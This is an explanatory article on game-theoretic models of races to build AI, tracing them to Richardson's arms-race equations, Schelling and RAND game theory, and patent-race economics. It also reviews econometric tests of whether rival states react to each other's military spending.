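# Game-theoretic models of AI development races and their arms-race ancestry

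## What a race model is and where AI race models come from

A race model is a formal model in which rivals compete to reach a goal first and choose how fast, or how safely, to go. In models of AI development, the rivals are companies or states, and the goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most economically or militarily important mental work. Researchers have published these models since the 2010s, basing them largely on earlier equations for arms races between states, the game theory of the early nuclear age, and the economics of patent competition.

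Race models are meant to explain why a developer who fears an accident would still hurry. People in the industry say they are in roughly that position. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories held that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability work so that safety work can keep up.

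AI developers who call for a slowdown may be insincere. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the New York legislator Alex Bores, who pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Race models describe another possibility, in which a developer sincerely wants everyone to slow down but its own best choice, given what the others are doing, is still to go fast.

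### The parts of a game

*Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) defines a game by its players, the strategies open to each, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, and it need not be money. The modeller must also specify what each player knows.

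Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, illustrate this with two friends choosing between two coffee shops. Call them Ann and Ben. They have different favourites, but each would rather have company than sit alone at the better shop. To put numbers on it, suppose that coffee at one's own favourite is worth 1, coffee at the other shop is worth 0, and company is worth *c*. If Ben goes to his favourite, Ann gets *c* by joining him and 1 by going to hers alone. With *c* = 2 she joins him, and Ben, who now has both his coffee and her company, has no reason to move either. They have reached a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Both friends at Ann's favourite is another. (There is a third, in which each picks at random and goes to the preferred shop three times in four.)

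Now let *c* be 0.5. Each friend goes to their own preferred shop whatever the other does, so they drink their coffee alone. Here *c* is a parameter, a number that the modeller fixes before solving the game and that the players cannot change. In this game, it matters only whether *c* is above or below 1.

Roussel and colleagues note that finding an equilibrium shows which outcomes are stable, but not what the other player will actually do. Predicting that is even harder if Ann does not know how much Ben values company. Game theorists call this uncertainty about other players' preferences incomplete information. In an AI race, a player may equally not know how far a rival has got.

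### Speed, safety and hazard

The safety-speed trade-off, the assumption that effort or time spent on safety slows a developer down, is usually what makes a game of this kind an AI race model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for its safety. Roussel and colleagues assume that safety holds back capability, since checks and staged deployments take time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, traces the trade-off to hardware. Capability research, safety research and service to customers all run on the same chips, so a laboratory that gives more chips to one use has fewer for the others.

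This trade-off is still an assumption, and it could be too strong. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. If customers paid enough for safety, a developer would give up less by being careful. Gan's own model softens the trade-off a little by assuming that half of a laboratory's normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power.

Models often represent the danger as a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs, given that it has not happened yet. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The monthly rates add up to 0.12, and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard applies only while the disaster has not yet happened.

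Many AI race models include a shared hazard, a danger created by one developer that falls on all of them. Each developer has a selfish reason to be careful, since its own accident would ruin it too, but that reason is too weak. Suppose three laboratories each have 100 at stake, and one speeds up, adding one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out all three. That laboratory loses 1 in expectation, while the three together lose 3. It neglects the other two laboratories' expected loss of 2, which Gan calls the hazard externality. These figures exclude losses to the rest of the world.

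In some models, the danger falls only on the developer who takes the risk. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Those who chose unsafe development moved faster but accumulated a private risk, capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

### Three lines of descent

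Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to write down the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In his model, each side's arms grow in response to the other's and shrink under the burden of their cost. The model has no choices or payoffs. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think" (quoted in Smith's 2020 review of later work, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*). In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), he admitted that treating large groups of people as deterministic was a caricature, though he thought it an instructive one. His lasting contribution is the action-reaction hypothesis, the claim that each rival's build-up is largely a response to the other's. The word "race" fits his model badly, however, because arms races lack the clear start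 and finish lines of athletic races, as the historian Joseph Maiolo observed (cited in Smith, 2020).

Game theory introduced choice, and much of its early military use was at RAND, a research organisation that began in December 1945 as a project to keep scientists working on military planning after the war. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* lists the mathematicians Lloyd Shapley and Melvin Dresher among its early contributors to game theory, and John von Neumann, often cited as the field's father, among its consultants. Albert Wohlstetter led a RAND study of air bases that helped shift American strategy toward deterrence by a force that could survive a first strike and hit back. His work inspired the economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* moved attention from games like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, to games that mix conflict with common interest.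 Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so out of fear that the other is about to.

The idea of a race with a finish line comes from economists' models of patent races, in which firms spend on research and the first to succeed takes the prize. The simplest versions, from around 1980, assume that a firm's past research has no effect on its present chances. Doraszelski (2003) explains that this follows from the probability distribution they use for the date of success. A firm with a 2 percent chance of a discovery this month has the same 2 percent chance after four years of failure. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. When they let experience accumulate, they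 found that under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start can make a rival drop out, unless the rival can leapfrog the leader.

One formula from their paper shows how much a rival reduces the value of a research project. Let *V* be the value of a patent, *c* the monthly cost of research, *r* the discount rate, and θ the rate at which each firm makes the discovery. A firm alone in the final stage of research expects to earn (θ*V* − *c*)/(*r* + θ). With one equal rival, it expects to earn (θ*V* − *c*)/(*r* + 2θ). If *V* is 100, *c* is 1, *r* is 0.005 and θ is 0.02, the possibility that the rival will finish first cuts the project's value from 40 to about 22.

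### What the AI models add

AI race models add two features to patent races of this sort, an accident that harms every player and a choice of how much safety to give up for speed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added both in a 2013 model that later authors treat as the foundation of the field. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh write that the shared risk of disaster distinguishes their AI model from the patent race models, including the one Fudenberg co-wrote four decades earlier.

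The patent formula, with invented numbers, can show the effect of this addition. Each of the two firms can cut safety, which raises its own discovery rate from 2 to 3 percent a month and adds *h* to the monthly hazard of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A disaster ends the race just as a rival's success does, so the hazard is added to the two discovery rates in the denominator. The firms' expected earnings are then as follows.

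| | *h* = 2 percent a month | *h* = 4 percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms careful | 22.2 each | 22.2 each |
| One firm cuts safety | 26.7 for that firm, 13.3 for the careful one | 21.1 for that firm, 10.5 for the careful one |
| Both firms cut safety | 19.0 each | 13.8 each |

When *h* is 2 percent, a firm does better by cutting safety whether its rival is careful (26.7 against 22.2) or cuts safety too (19.0 against 13.3). Both firms therefore cut safety, and both end up worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At 4 percent, a firm does better by staying careful if its rival is careful, but still does better by cutting safety if its rival does. Both firms staying careful and both cutting safety are now equilibria, which makes this a coordination game. The change happens at *h* = 3.5 percent. A larger danger therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee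 it, and firms that fear an accident and account for its risk correctly can still cut safety.

In the example, a disaster is no worse for a firm than losing, since both leave it with nothing. Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to harm a player more than a safe victory would benefit it, which gives players more reason for restraint.

This small game draws on all three ancestors. The prize and the hazard rate come from the patent race, and the mix of rivalry and common interest comes from Schelling. As in Richardson's model, each side responds to the other, but here a firm responds because doing so raises its payoff.

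### Laboratories and states

The racers differ from model to model. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximizing firms, and Gan models three laboratories. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper that explicitly takes up the game theory of the nuclear era, models the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues also model two states.

The same mathematics can model races between firms and races between states, but the inputs differ. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind still earns a profit, though a smaller one. By contrast, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the race between states that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. The remedies also differ, because a government can impose a common rule on its firms but no authority could impose one on the US and China. In Gan's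 illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a common rule would extend this to 69 months. Amodei's plan for pacing accordingly has separate steps for coordination among companies, parts of which need government support because they are legally difficult, and for coordination among governments, where compliance is hard to verify.

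Authors often apply results or evidence from one kind of race to the other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that their results for firms might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that players perceive the geopolitical loss from coming second as infinite, then cites as evidence the 2024 resignations of safety researchers from commercial laboratories such as OpenAI. Those resignations may well show that a company traded safety for speed, but they are poor evidence of how a state values second place. The two races also affect each other. Bessent's reason for not pausing was that China would not pause, which made the race between states an argument against restraining the race between firms. A model with only one set of players omits that link.

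### Measurement and the older criticisms

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses payoff tables in which only the ranking of outcomes is supposed to matter. But a ranking can depend on the size of a parameter, as it did for the two firms, whose ranking changed when the added hazard passed 3.5 percent a month. Gan states that the figures in the 18-month scenario are not estimates. The 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed comes from another group's worked example, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research. Can anyone measure these parameters, or do the conclusions depend on values the modeller picked?

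Richardson faced the same difficulty. He wrote in 1951 that there had been only three great arms races, too few for reliable statistics. Smith reports his critics' objection that two sides' military spending can grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, with neither reacting to the other, and produce the same figures. AI race models have players who think, which Richardson's did not, but it is much less clear that they avoid the other criticisms of the Cold War models.

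## Richardson's equations for an arms race

Richardson (1881–1953) was a meteorologist who left jobs more than once because of his pacifism. During the First World War, the British Meteorological Office wanted him to work out how ground tremors could reveal the position of guns. He avoided the task and later resigned to join the ambulance unit, according to *Lewis Fry Richardson* (Watson, 2026). The office took him back after the war, but he left again in 1920 because the Air Ministry had taken it over. In 1940 he retired early from running a technical college to study war full time, and turned down a university chair in meteorology to do so. Neither of his two books on war found a publisher in his lifetime. They came out seven years after his death with the help of a subsidy, according to *Richardson on war* (Körner, 1996).

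Richardson's profession and religion both affected how he thought about war. Rapoport (1978) explains in *Three Modes of Conflict* that no meteorologist of the time doubted that the weather obeyed physical laws, even though forecasts were poor because the observations were incomplete and the calculations enormous. Richardson believed the same of large-scale social events, so their predictability was a matter of degree. As a pacifist, he had little interest in who had started a war or why. He saw wars as disasters, like typhoons or epidemics, and wanted to know what sort of system produced them.

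### The three terms

Call the two countries A and B, and let *x* and *y* be their levels of arms, for instance their yearly military spending. Richardson wrote one equation for how fast each level changes:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The first term in A's equation, *ky*, is its reaction to B. If *k* is 0.2, B's spending of 100 pushes A to raise its own spending by 20 a year. The second, −*ax*, is fatigue, the drag from the cost of A's existing arms. The third, *g*, is a standing grievance that does not depend on either side's arms. It is positive if A is dissatisfied and negative if A is content. *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* (Sheikh and Aslam, 2015) mentions past defeats and territorial or religious disputes as possible sources. B's equation has the same three terms with its own constants.

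Smith points out that *a* in the fatigue term could stand for exhaustion, as Richardson intended. It could also stand for bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a government moves toward the level of arms it wants. The equation is the same under all three interpretations.

Some results follow without solving the equations. If both countries scrap all their arms, *x* and *y* are zero, and A's arms start to grow again at the rate *g* and B's at the rate *h*. Disarmament therefore does not last unless the grievances end too. If only B disarms, its arms start to grow again at the rate *lx* + *h*, which is higher the better armed A is.

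### The balance point and when it is stable

Spending stops changing when both equations equal zero. The first then gives *x* = (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, and the second gives *y* = (*lx* + *h*)/*b*. Substituting each into the other gives the balance point:

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*)  and  *y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

A balance point matters only if the countries return to it after a disturbance. Suppose B adds one unit of arms. A's spending eventually settles *k*/*a* higher in response, and B then responds by adding *kl*/*ab*. The balance is stable if *ab* exceeds *kl*, because each round of responses is then smaller than the last and the disturbance dies out. If *kl* is larger, each round is bigger and spending keeps growing. The full solution of the equations gives the same condition. The balance can be stable even when one country reacts very strongly, as long as the other reacts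 weakly enough.

In an invented example, *a* = *b* = 0.3, *k* = *l* = 0.2 and *g* = *h* = 10. The balance is stable because *ab* (0.09) is greater than *kl* (0.04), and both countries settle at 5/0.05 = 100. At that level A's reaction adds 20 a year, its grievance adds 10, and its fatigue takes away 30.

If the two countries become more fearful, so that *k* and *l* rise to 0.4, then *kl* is 0.16, well above *ab*. The formula gives a balance point of −100, and spending grows without limit from any ordinary starting level. The table shows each country's spending over thirty years, including two further cases in which both countries are content (*g* = *h* = −10).

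| Constants | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = *l* = 0.2, grievance 10 | 50 | 82 | 93 | 98 |
| *k* = *l* = 0.4, grievance 10 | 100 | 444 | 1,378 | 3,917 |
| *k* = *l* = 0.4, grievance −10 | 105 | 114 | 137 | 200 |
| *k* = *l* = 0.4, grievance −10 | 95 | 86 | 63 | 0 |

In the last two rows, neither country has any grievance, and the rows differ only in whether spending starts above or below 100. The countries race if it starts at 105 but disarm completely if it starts at 95. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* draws attention to this case because it is hard for one country to know whether another is hostile. Richardson suspected that much of what people call aggressive intent is defensiveness, meaning a large *k* rather than a large *g*.

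Stability also depends on what each country reacts to. Richardson considered a version in which A responds to the gap between the two levels, *y* − *x*, rather than to all of B's arms. This version is always stable. With a reaction strength of 0.4 and the other numbers as before, both countries settle at 33. Richardson accepted that such rivalry had some effect, but he rejected this version as an adequate description because arms races do happen.

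Smith notes that three countries may also be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. In the stable version of the example, each country has a reaction of 0.2 and a fatigue of 0.3. If each faces two rivals, its reactions add up to 0.4, which exceeds its fatigue, and spending grows without limit.

### The budgets of 1909 to 1913

Richardson tested the equations on the arms race before the First World War, treating France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. He used the budgets below, given in millions of pounds.

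| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Both alliances | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |
| Rise on the previous year | | 5.6 | 10.1 | 23.8 | 50.3 |

The alliances were of similar size, so he assumed that they had the same reaction (*k* = *l*) and the same fatigue (*a* = *b*). Adding the two equations then gives one equation for their combined arms:

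d(*x* + *y*)/d*t* = (*k* − *a*)(*x* + *y*) + *g* + *h*

Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, also redefined *x* as "threats minus co-operation", because the two groups of nations kept trading, travelling and writing to each other while they armed. A negative *x* then meant that cooperation outweighed threats. He assumed that cooperation was constant, so he could still use the budgets. If the equations are right, a graph of the yearly rise in combined spending against its level should be a straight line with a slope of *k* − *a*.

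Five years of budgets give four points, one for each yearly rise. They lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.73 per year, which accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rises. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson as writing that he had been "incredulous" about the fit but could find no simple mistake. He concluded that foreign politics at the time had "a rather machine-like quality", somewhere between the predictability of the moon and "the freedom of an unmarried young man".

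The line reaches zero growth at a combined budget of about £194 million, which Richardson took as the amount of arms that goodwill between the alliances could just have offset. They spent £199 million in 1909. Rapoport points out that if they had spent £5 million less, the model would have predicted disarmament, as in the last row of the earlier table, but he adds that nobody should take this entirely seriously. The conclusion extends a line beyond the four points that determine it, and it assumes that goodwill stayed constant through five years of growing hostility.

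### Reaction and fatigue in the same number

The good fit is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, even apart from the small number of points, because the slope gives only the difference between reaction and fatigue. A slope of 0.73 could mean a reaction of 0.93 and a fatigue of 0.20, or a reaction of 1.73 and a fatigue of 1.00. It could even mean that *k* is zero and *a* is −0.73, which is the purely domestic growth that Richardson's critics had in mind. All three give the same line, so more years of combined budgets would not have helped to tell them apart. This is an identification problem, meaning that the available data cannot, even in principle, distinguish one parameter value or model from another.

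Subtracting B's equation from A's gives an equation for the gap between the two alliances' budgets, with a slope of −(*k* + *a*). Together with the first slope, this would determine *k* and *a*. With a negative slope, the gap should grow more slowly the wider it gets, but between 1909 and 1912 it widened by £2.6 million, then £6.7 million, then £10.6 million. In 1913 it shrank by £6.9 million as the German budget jumped. The best line through those four changes fits very poorly and gives a *k* + *a* of about 0.26. Combined with the first slope, this makes fatigue negative, which means that being heavily armed would lead an alliance to arm faster.

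So only the total follows the smooth curve, not its two parts. This may be because the alliances had different constants, contrary to the assumption, and Germany may also have reacted to its rivals with a delay that the equations leave out. Allowing different constants would mean estimating three for each alliance from four yearly changes, which is too few to test the equations. Later researchers had longer series and estimated each country's reaction separately, as Sheikh and Aslam did for Pakistan and India.

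### From reactions to choices

Richardson did not think governments were bound to behave like this. His remark that the equations describe people who do not stop to think was partly a warning, since a runaway race might stop if somebody did think. But the equations cannot show what thinking would change. In the second row of the earlier table, each country's spending rises from 100 to almost 4,000, and neither country ever foresees that the other will match its next increase. The constants are also fixed, so the equations cannot show how a government would respond to a treaty or a rival's promise.

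This gap led Rapoport to game theory. He asked what is likely to happen if people do think, and noted that rulers and generals tend to see themselves as players in a game of strategy, not as part of the weather. Later theorists also wanted to model the use of weapons as a choice. Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) models states that decide in each period whether to arm and whether to attack.

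One way to bring in choice is to keep Richardson's lines and give the players a reason to follow them. *Some simple models of arms races* (Intriligator, 1964), a RAND memorandum, restated the model in terms of reaction curves, which show the best stock of weapons for one side given the other side's stock. As an invented example, suppose A's payoff is (*ky* + *g*)*x* − *ax*²/2 − *my*, where *m* is the harm that each unit of B's arms does to A. A's best choice of *x* is then (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, the same line that gave Richardson's balance point. If B has a payoff of the same form, the balance at 100 in the calm example is a Nash equilibrium. Richardson's equation then describes A moving gradually toward its best choice, with *a* as the speed, which is one of the readings that Smith lists.

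The harm *m* affects whether the countries would be better off if both disarmed, but it does not affect A's choice, because A cannot control B's arms. Each country's payoff is 0 if both disarm. At the equilibrium it is 500 if *m* is 10 and −500 if *m* is 20, so they would prefer mutual disarmament only in the second case. Each spends 100 in both cases, so one could not tell from their budgets which case they were in.

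## Did rival states really answer each other's arms?

Richardson's budget data for 1909 to 1913 could not show whether either alliance was reacting to the other. By the 1960s the question mattered for American policy, because the United States was deciding whether to build a defence against ballistic missiles and critics feared that the Soviet Union would respond by building more missiles.

### The hypothesis as McNamara put it

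Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, stated the action-reaction hypothesis in a speech to newspaper editors and publishers in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that, whatever the two sides intended, a nuclear build-up on either side, or even the realistic possibility of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014)). His main example was a heavy US anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which he said the Soviets would cancel out by adding enough offensive weapons (archive summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967)). In the same speech he announced a lighter system, meant to defend against China.

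The mechanism behind the hypothesis is cautious planning. In *Mutual Deterrence*, an extract from the speech, McNamara (1967) explained that the United States had to assume a "worst plausible case" and be able to destroy the attacker's society even after absorbing a surprise attack. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he estimated that 400 of them could kill over a third of the Soviet population. An equally cautious Soviet planner would worry about what the rest were for. In 1962 McNamara had privately advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces "and double it".

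George Rathjens, an MIT professor and former defence official, made a similar case in "The Dynamics of the Arms Race" (*Scientific American*, 1969). He thought reactions were often premature or exaggerated, and that neither side could curb the race without knowing more about the other's intentions and capabilities.

If the hypothesis is right, a rise in one side's budget should lead to a rise in the other's. When one side builds a new weapon, the other should copy it or counter it, for example by adding missiles to overwhelm an ABM system. Restraint by one side should also slow the other's buildup, which is why the hypothesis appealed to supporters of arms control.

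### Does a rival's past spending help to predict one's own?

The usual way to tell a reaction from purely domestic growth is a Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger. The researcher first predicts a country's spending from its own past, then adds the rival's past spending and checks whether the predictions improve by more than chance would allow. In the simplest version, with *x* as A's spending and *y* as B's, the equation is

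*y*(this year) = *c* + *p* × *y*(last year) + *q* × *x*(last year) + error

If *q* is zero, A's past spending adds nothing. Richardson's equation for B takes the same form in yearly steps, with *q* as B's reaction to A and *p* as one minus B's fatigue. In the stable example, where fatigue was 0.3 and the reaction 0.2, *p* would be 0.7 and *q* 0.2.

Suppose both budgets normally grow by 5 percent a year. They rise together almost perfectly, but knowing A's budget doesn't improve a prediction of B's based on B's own past. The useful evidence comes from years when a budget departs from its trend. If A's budget jumps 10 above its trend, and B's tends to be 2 above its own trend a year later, the estimate of *q* is 0.2. In a Richardson race, B's departures from trend must also predict A's. The test doesn't prove causation in the ordinary sense, because something else could have moved A's budget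 first and B's later.

Stephen Majeski and David Jones applied tests of this kind to twelve pairs of states in *Arms Race Modeling* (1981). Most pairs were independent, meaning neither side's past spending helped predict the other's. Researchers had picked such pairs because they looked like arms races, so the result was awkward for the hypothesis.

### Two regional rivalries

*Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2008) describes India and Pakistan as one of the few pairs of states for which researchers have found consistent evidence of a Richardson-type arms race. *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007), a survey for the *Handbook of Defense Economics*, uses the pair as its worked example of estimating Richardson's model.

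Ido Oren complained in 1994 that earlier studies of India and Pakistan had found every possible combination of signs and significance levels for the two countries' reactions to each other's military spending. He then added an index of hostility between them, based on records of events. *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2007) reports that hostility was associated with higher military spending, but each country's reaction to the other's spending became negative. On this reading, India and Pakistan both armed when relations were bad, which made them look as if they were responding to each other's budgets.

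Oren's result has another possible explanation. If a Pakistani arms purchase increases hostility and India spends more as a result, India has reacted to Pakistan's arms indirectly. A model that holds hostility constant leaves out this indirect reaction.

The evidence for a race between Greece and Turkey is weaker. Dunne and colleagues write that researchers have tried many theories and statistical methods on the pair without finding clear evidence of one. In their survey, Dunne and Smith used the pair to illustrate a method suited to game theory, in which spending switches between distinct states, such as high and low, instead of adjusting smoothly. Such a model can represent a government that keeps its budget steady for years and then changes it, which Richardson's equations cannot.

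### Many countries at once

A single pair of countries yields only a few decades of data, so economists have also pooled data from many countries into a panel. In their two papers, Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith try to explain a country's military burden, the share of national income spent on its armed forces. They compare each country with itself over time and allow for income, population, war and democracy. They also distinguish a country's rivals from its "security web", which includes the rivals as well as friendly neighbours and regional powers. The table converts their estimates into the change in a country's burden when the others double their spending.

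| | 98 developing countries, 1981–1997 | 136 countries, 1988–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals double their spending | +2.7 percent | +0.5 percent (not significant) |
| The whole security web doubles its spending | −2.1 percent (barely significant) | +8.7 percent |
| Countries that spend significantly more when rivals do | 19 of 48 | 8 of 35 |
| Countries that spend significantly less when rivals do | 5 of 48 | 5 of 35 |

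(In the right-hand column, all but the first figure come from a version that leaves out most members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact.)

The two sets of results nearly contradict each other, although the periods overlap by ten years. In the earlier data, countries responded to rivals and not to their neighbours in general. In the later data it was the other way round. The samples differ, and the spending figures came from a US government agency in the first case and a Stockholm research institute in the second. Even by the larger estimate, a country whose rivals doubled their forces would raise its military spending only from, say, 3 percent of national income to 3.08 percent.

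Averages may hide strong reactions in particular countries, so the researchers also estimated each country's reaction separately. Thirteen of the 35 estimates in the later data were significant, when chance alone would produce only two to four. Some countries therefore probably do react, but in opposite directions. Turkey spent more when its rivals did and Pakistan spent less, while Greece and India showed no clear response. The famous rivalries between Greece and Turkey and between India and Pakistan therefore don't look like mutual races in these data. Dunne and colleagues advise extreme caution about the individual figures, since each rests on at most sixteen years of data.

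These estimates also leave out the country's own past spending, so they are not Granger tests. When the researchers added the previous year's burden to the 2008 model, the estimated effect of rivals was 0.00. This version comes closer to the question McNamara raised, but adding past spending to a model that compares each country with itself over time biases the estimates when the data cover so few years.

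Even a clear positive result would be hard to interpret. Dunne and colleagues (2007) point out that rivals' total spending can rise because an existing rival buys more arms or because a former friend becomes a rival. A country that arms after a neighbour turns hostile may be responding to the hostility rather than to any change in the neighbour's arms.

Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found a fairly large effect of neighbours' spending in a separate panel, but they attributed it to emulation rather than threat. They used this effect to calculate an arms race multiplier. If each of two countries matches a fraction *b* of the other's increase, one extra unit of spending by either raises their combined spending by 1/(1 − *b*) units. With *b* at 0.2, the total increase is 1.25 units. The multiplier is the same whether governments fear their neighbours or just copy them, but the two call for different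 policies.

### Why the tests are so inconclusive

A military budget is a poor measure of the threat a country poses to its rival. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) point out in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* that the United States pays volunteers, while Russia and China spend much less on personnel because they have conscription and lower labour costs. Countries with equal budgets therefore end up with unequal forces. A government can also react to a rival without changing its total spending, for example by moving money from bombers to missiles because the rival is building an ABM system.

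Many of the figures are also wrong. The Soviet Union announced a military budget far below its actual spending, and China's official figures are uncertain too. Random errors in a rival's figures tend to make the rival's influence look smaller than it is. Governments act on what they believe at the time, which may differ from the figures historians later settle on. Time's *The ABM* describes how Americans feared a "missile gap" in 1960, concluded in 1965 that the Soviets had given up competing on numbers, and then saw them surge ahead.

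Short series make these problems worse. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, complained that researchers often had to apply "almost ridiculously oversimplified models" to a few unreliable observations. With six observations and four explanatory variables, a model must account for more than 99 percent of the variation before its fit is statistically significant. More data do not solve every problem. Suppose that a fraction *a* of last year's budget carries over into this year's, and that a fraction *r* of any unexplained shock also carries over, as it might in a long war. As the series grows, the standard method's estimate of *a* approaches (*a* + *r*)/(1 + *ar*). If both fractions are 0.5, the estimate approaches 0.8. A Granger test that overstates the effect of a country's own past budgets in this way may leave too little variation to attribute to its rival.

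Shocks that affect several states at once can make them seem to be reacting to each other when they are not. In the 2008 panel, twelve Middle Eastern countries had military burdens about 16 percent higher than otherwise expected during the Iraq crises of 1990–91 and 2002–03. Anyone who looked at only two of them would have seen their budgets rise together. The researchers could allow for the Iraq crises because their dates are well known, but a local insurgency or a rumour of a coup is harder to include.

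McNamara's own version of the hypothesis poses a further problem because it includes reactions to moves a rival has not yet made. Suppose A announces a missile defence this year but spends most of the money in three years, and B starts buying extra missiles next year. B's spending rises first, so a Granger test would suggest that A was reacting to B. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, list expectations among the main difficulties in estimating these models, along with identification and the stability of the coefficients over time.

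That last difficulty may be the most serious for Richardson's model, because its constants are fixed. Dunne and Smith conclude that there is little theoretical reason to expect constant reactions and that the empirical studies largely confirm this. Two governments might watch each other's budgets closely during a crisis and hardly at all ten years later, so an estimate that averages the two periods would describe neither accurately.

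### Wohlstetter's attack

Albert Wohlstetter, whose RAND study of air bases helped shape deterrence policy, argued in *Foreign Policy* in 1974 that there was no strategic arms race of the kind McNamara described. Worst-case planning should make a government overestimate its rival, but Wohlstetter found that the United States had tended to underestimate how fast the Soviets would deploy nuclear forces. He also denied that the competition was a misunderstanding between powers with the same interests, because some of their important interests conflicted.

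He also called the action-reaction idea a "portentous tautology". If copying a weapon, countering it with a different one and waiting five years to respond all count as reactions, almost no history could contradict the hypothesis. This objection seems particularly damaging to me-too versions of the argument, but McNamara's claim about ABM was more specific and could have turned out false.

Andrew Marshall reached a similar conclusion in a 1972 RAND study. He found no "well-documented rapid action-reaction cycle" and described the public debate as almost free of data. David Trachtenberg quoted the study at a symposium that Payne (2021) introduced in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. Trachtenberg and his colleagues wrote a study with the same title.

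That study is the fullest recent restatement of Wohlstetter's case. It comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, which favours American nuclear build-ups. Payne, who co-founded the institute, calls the opposing view part of a "blame America first" mentality. One of the study's main statistics is that US defence spending fell by 38 percent in real terms between 1968 and 1978, while Soviet nuclear forces grew enormously. But 1968 was near the height of the Vietnam War, so part of the fall had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

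The study also disputes only part of the action-reaction hypothesis. Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the two powers influenced each other, and mainly deny that the United States led the process. Payne says that American programmes since the 1960s were reactions to Soviet and other foreign ones, which is still an action-reaction claim, but with a different country moving first. The study also includes an example of a reaction in the opposite direction. The former defence official Richard Perle argues that when McNamara froze the number of Minuteman missile silos at 1,000, the Soviets could design a force to deal with a known number of targets.

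### Explanations from inside each country

If rivals don't drive a build-up, the causes must be domestic. In the same 1967 speech, McNamara described a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry: once a weapon works, there is pressure to buy far too many of it. Herbert York, a former head of a US weapons laboratory, blamed "technological exuberance". Others have pointed to bureaucratic inertia, and some new weapons just replace old ones that are wearing out.

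The best evidence for a domestic explanation concerns the Soviet Union. A 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment concluded that the Soviets responded to advances in American technology, but that the size of their build-up was due mainly to a defence industry that needed steady production. Tests could therefore find a reaction in the accuracy of missiles but not in their number. The technological explanation is weaker for the United States, where new missile technology met considerable resistance, according to the strategic analyst William Van Cleave.

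Domestic pressure and rivalry can also work together. An air force that wants a new bomber is more likely to get one if a rival state has just built its own. The rival's bomber then affects the decision even if the air force wants one for reasons unrelated to defence.

### What the critics leave standing

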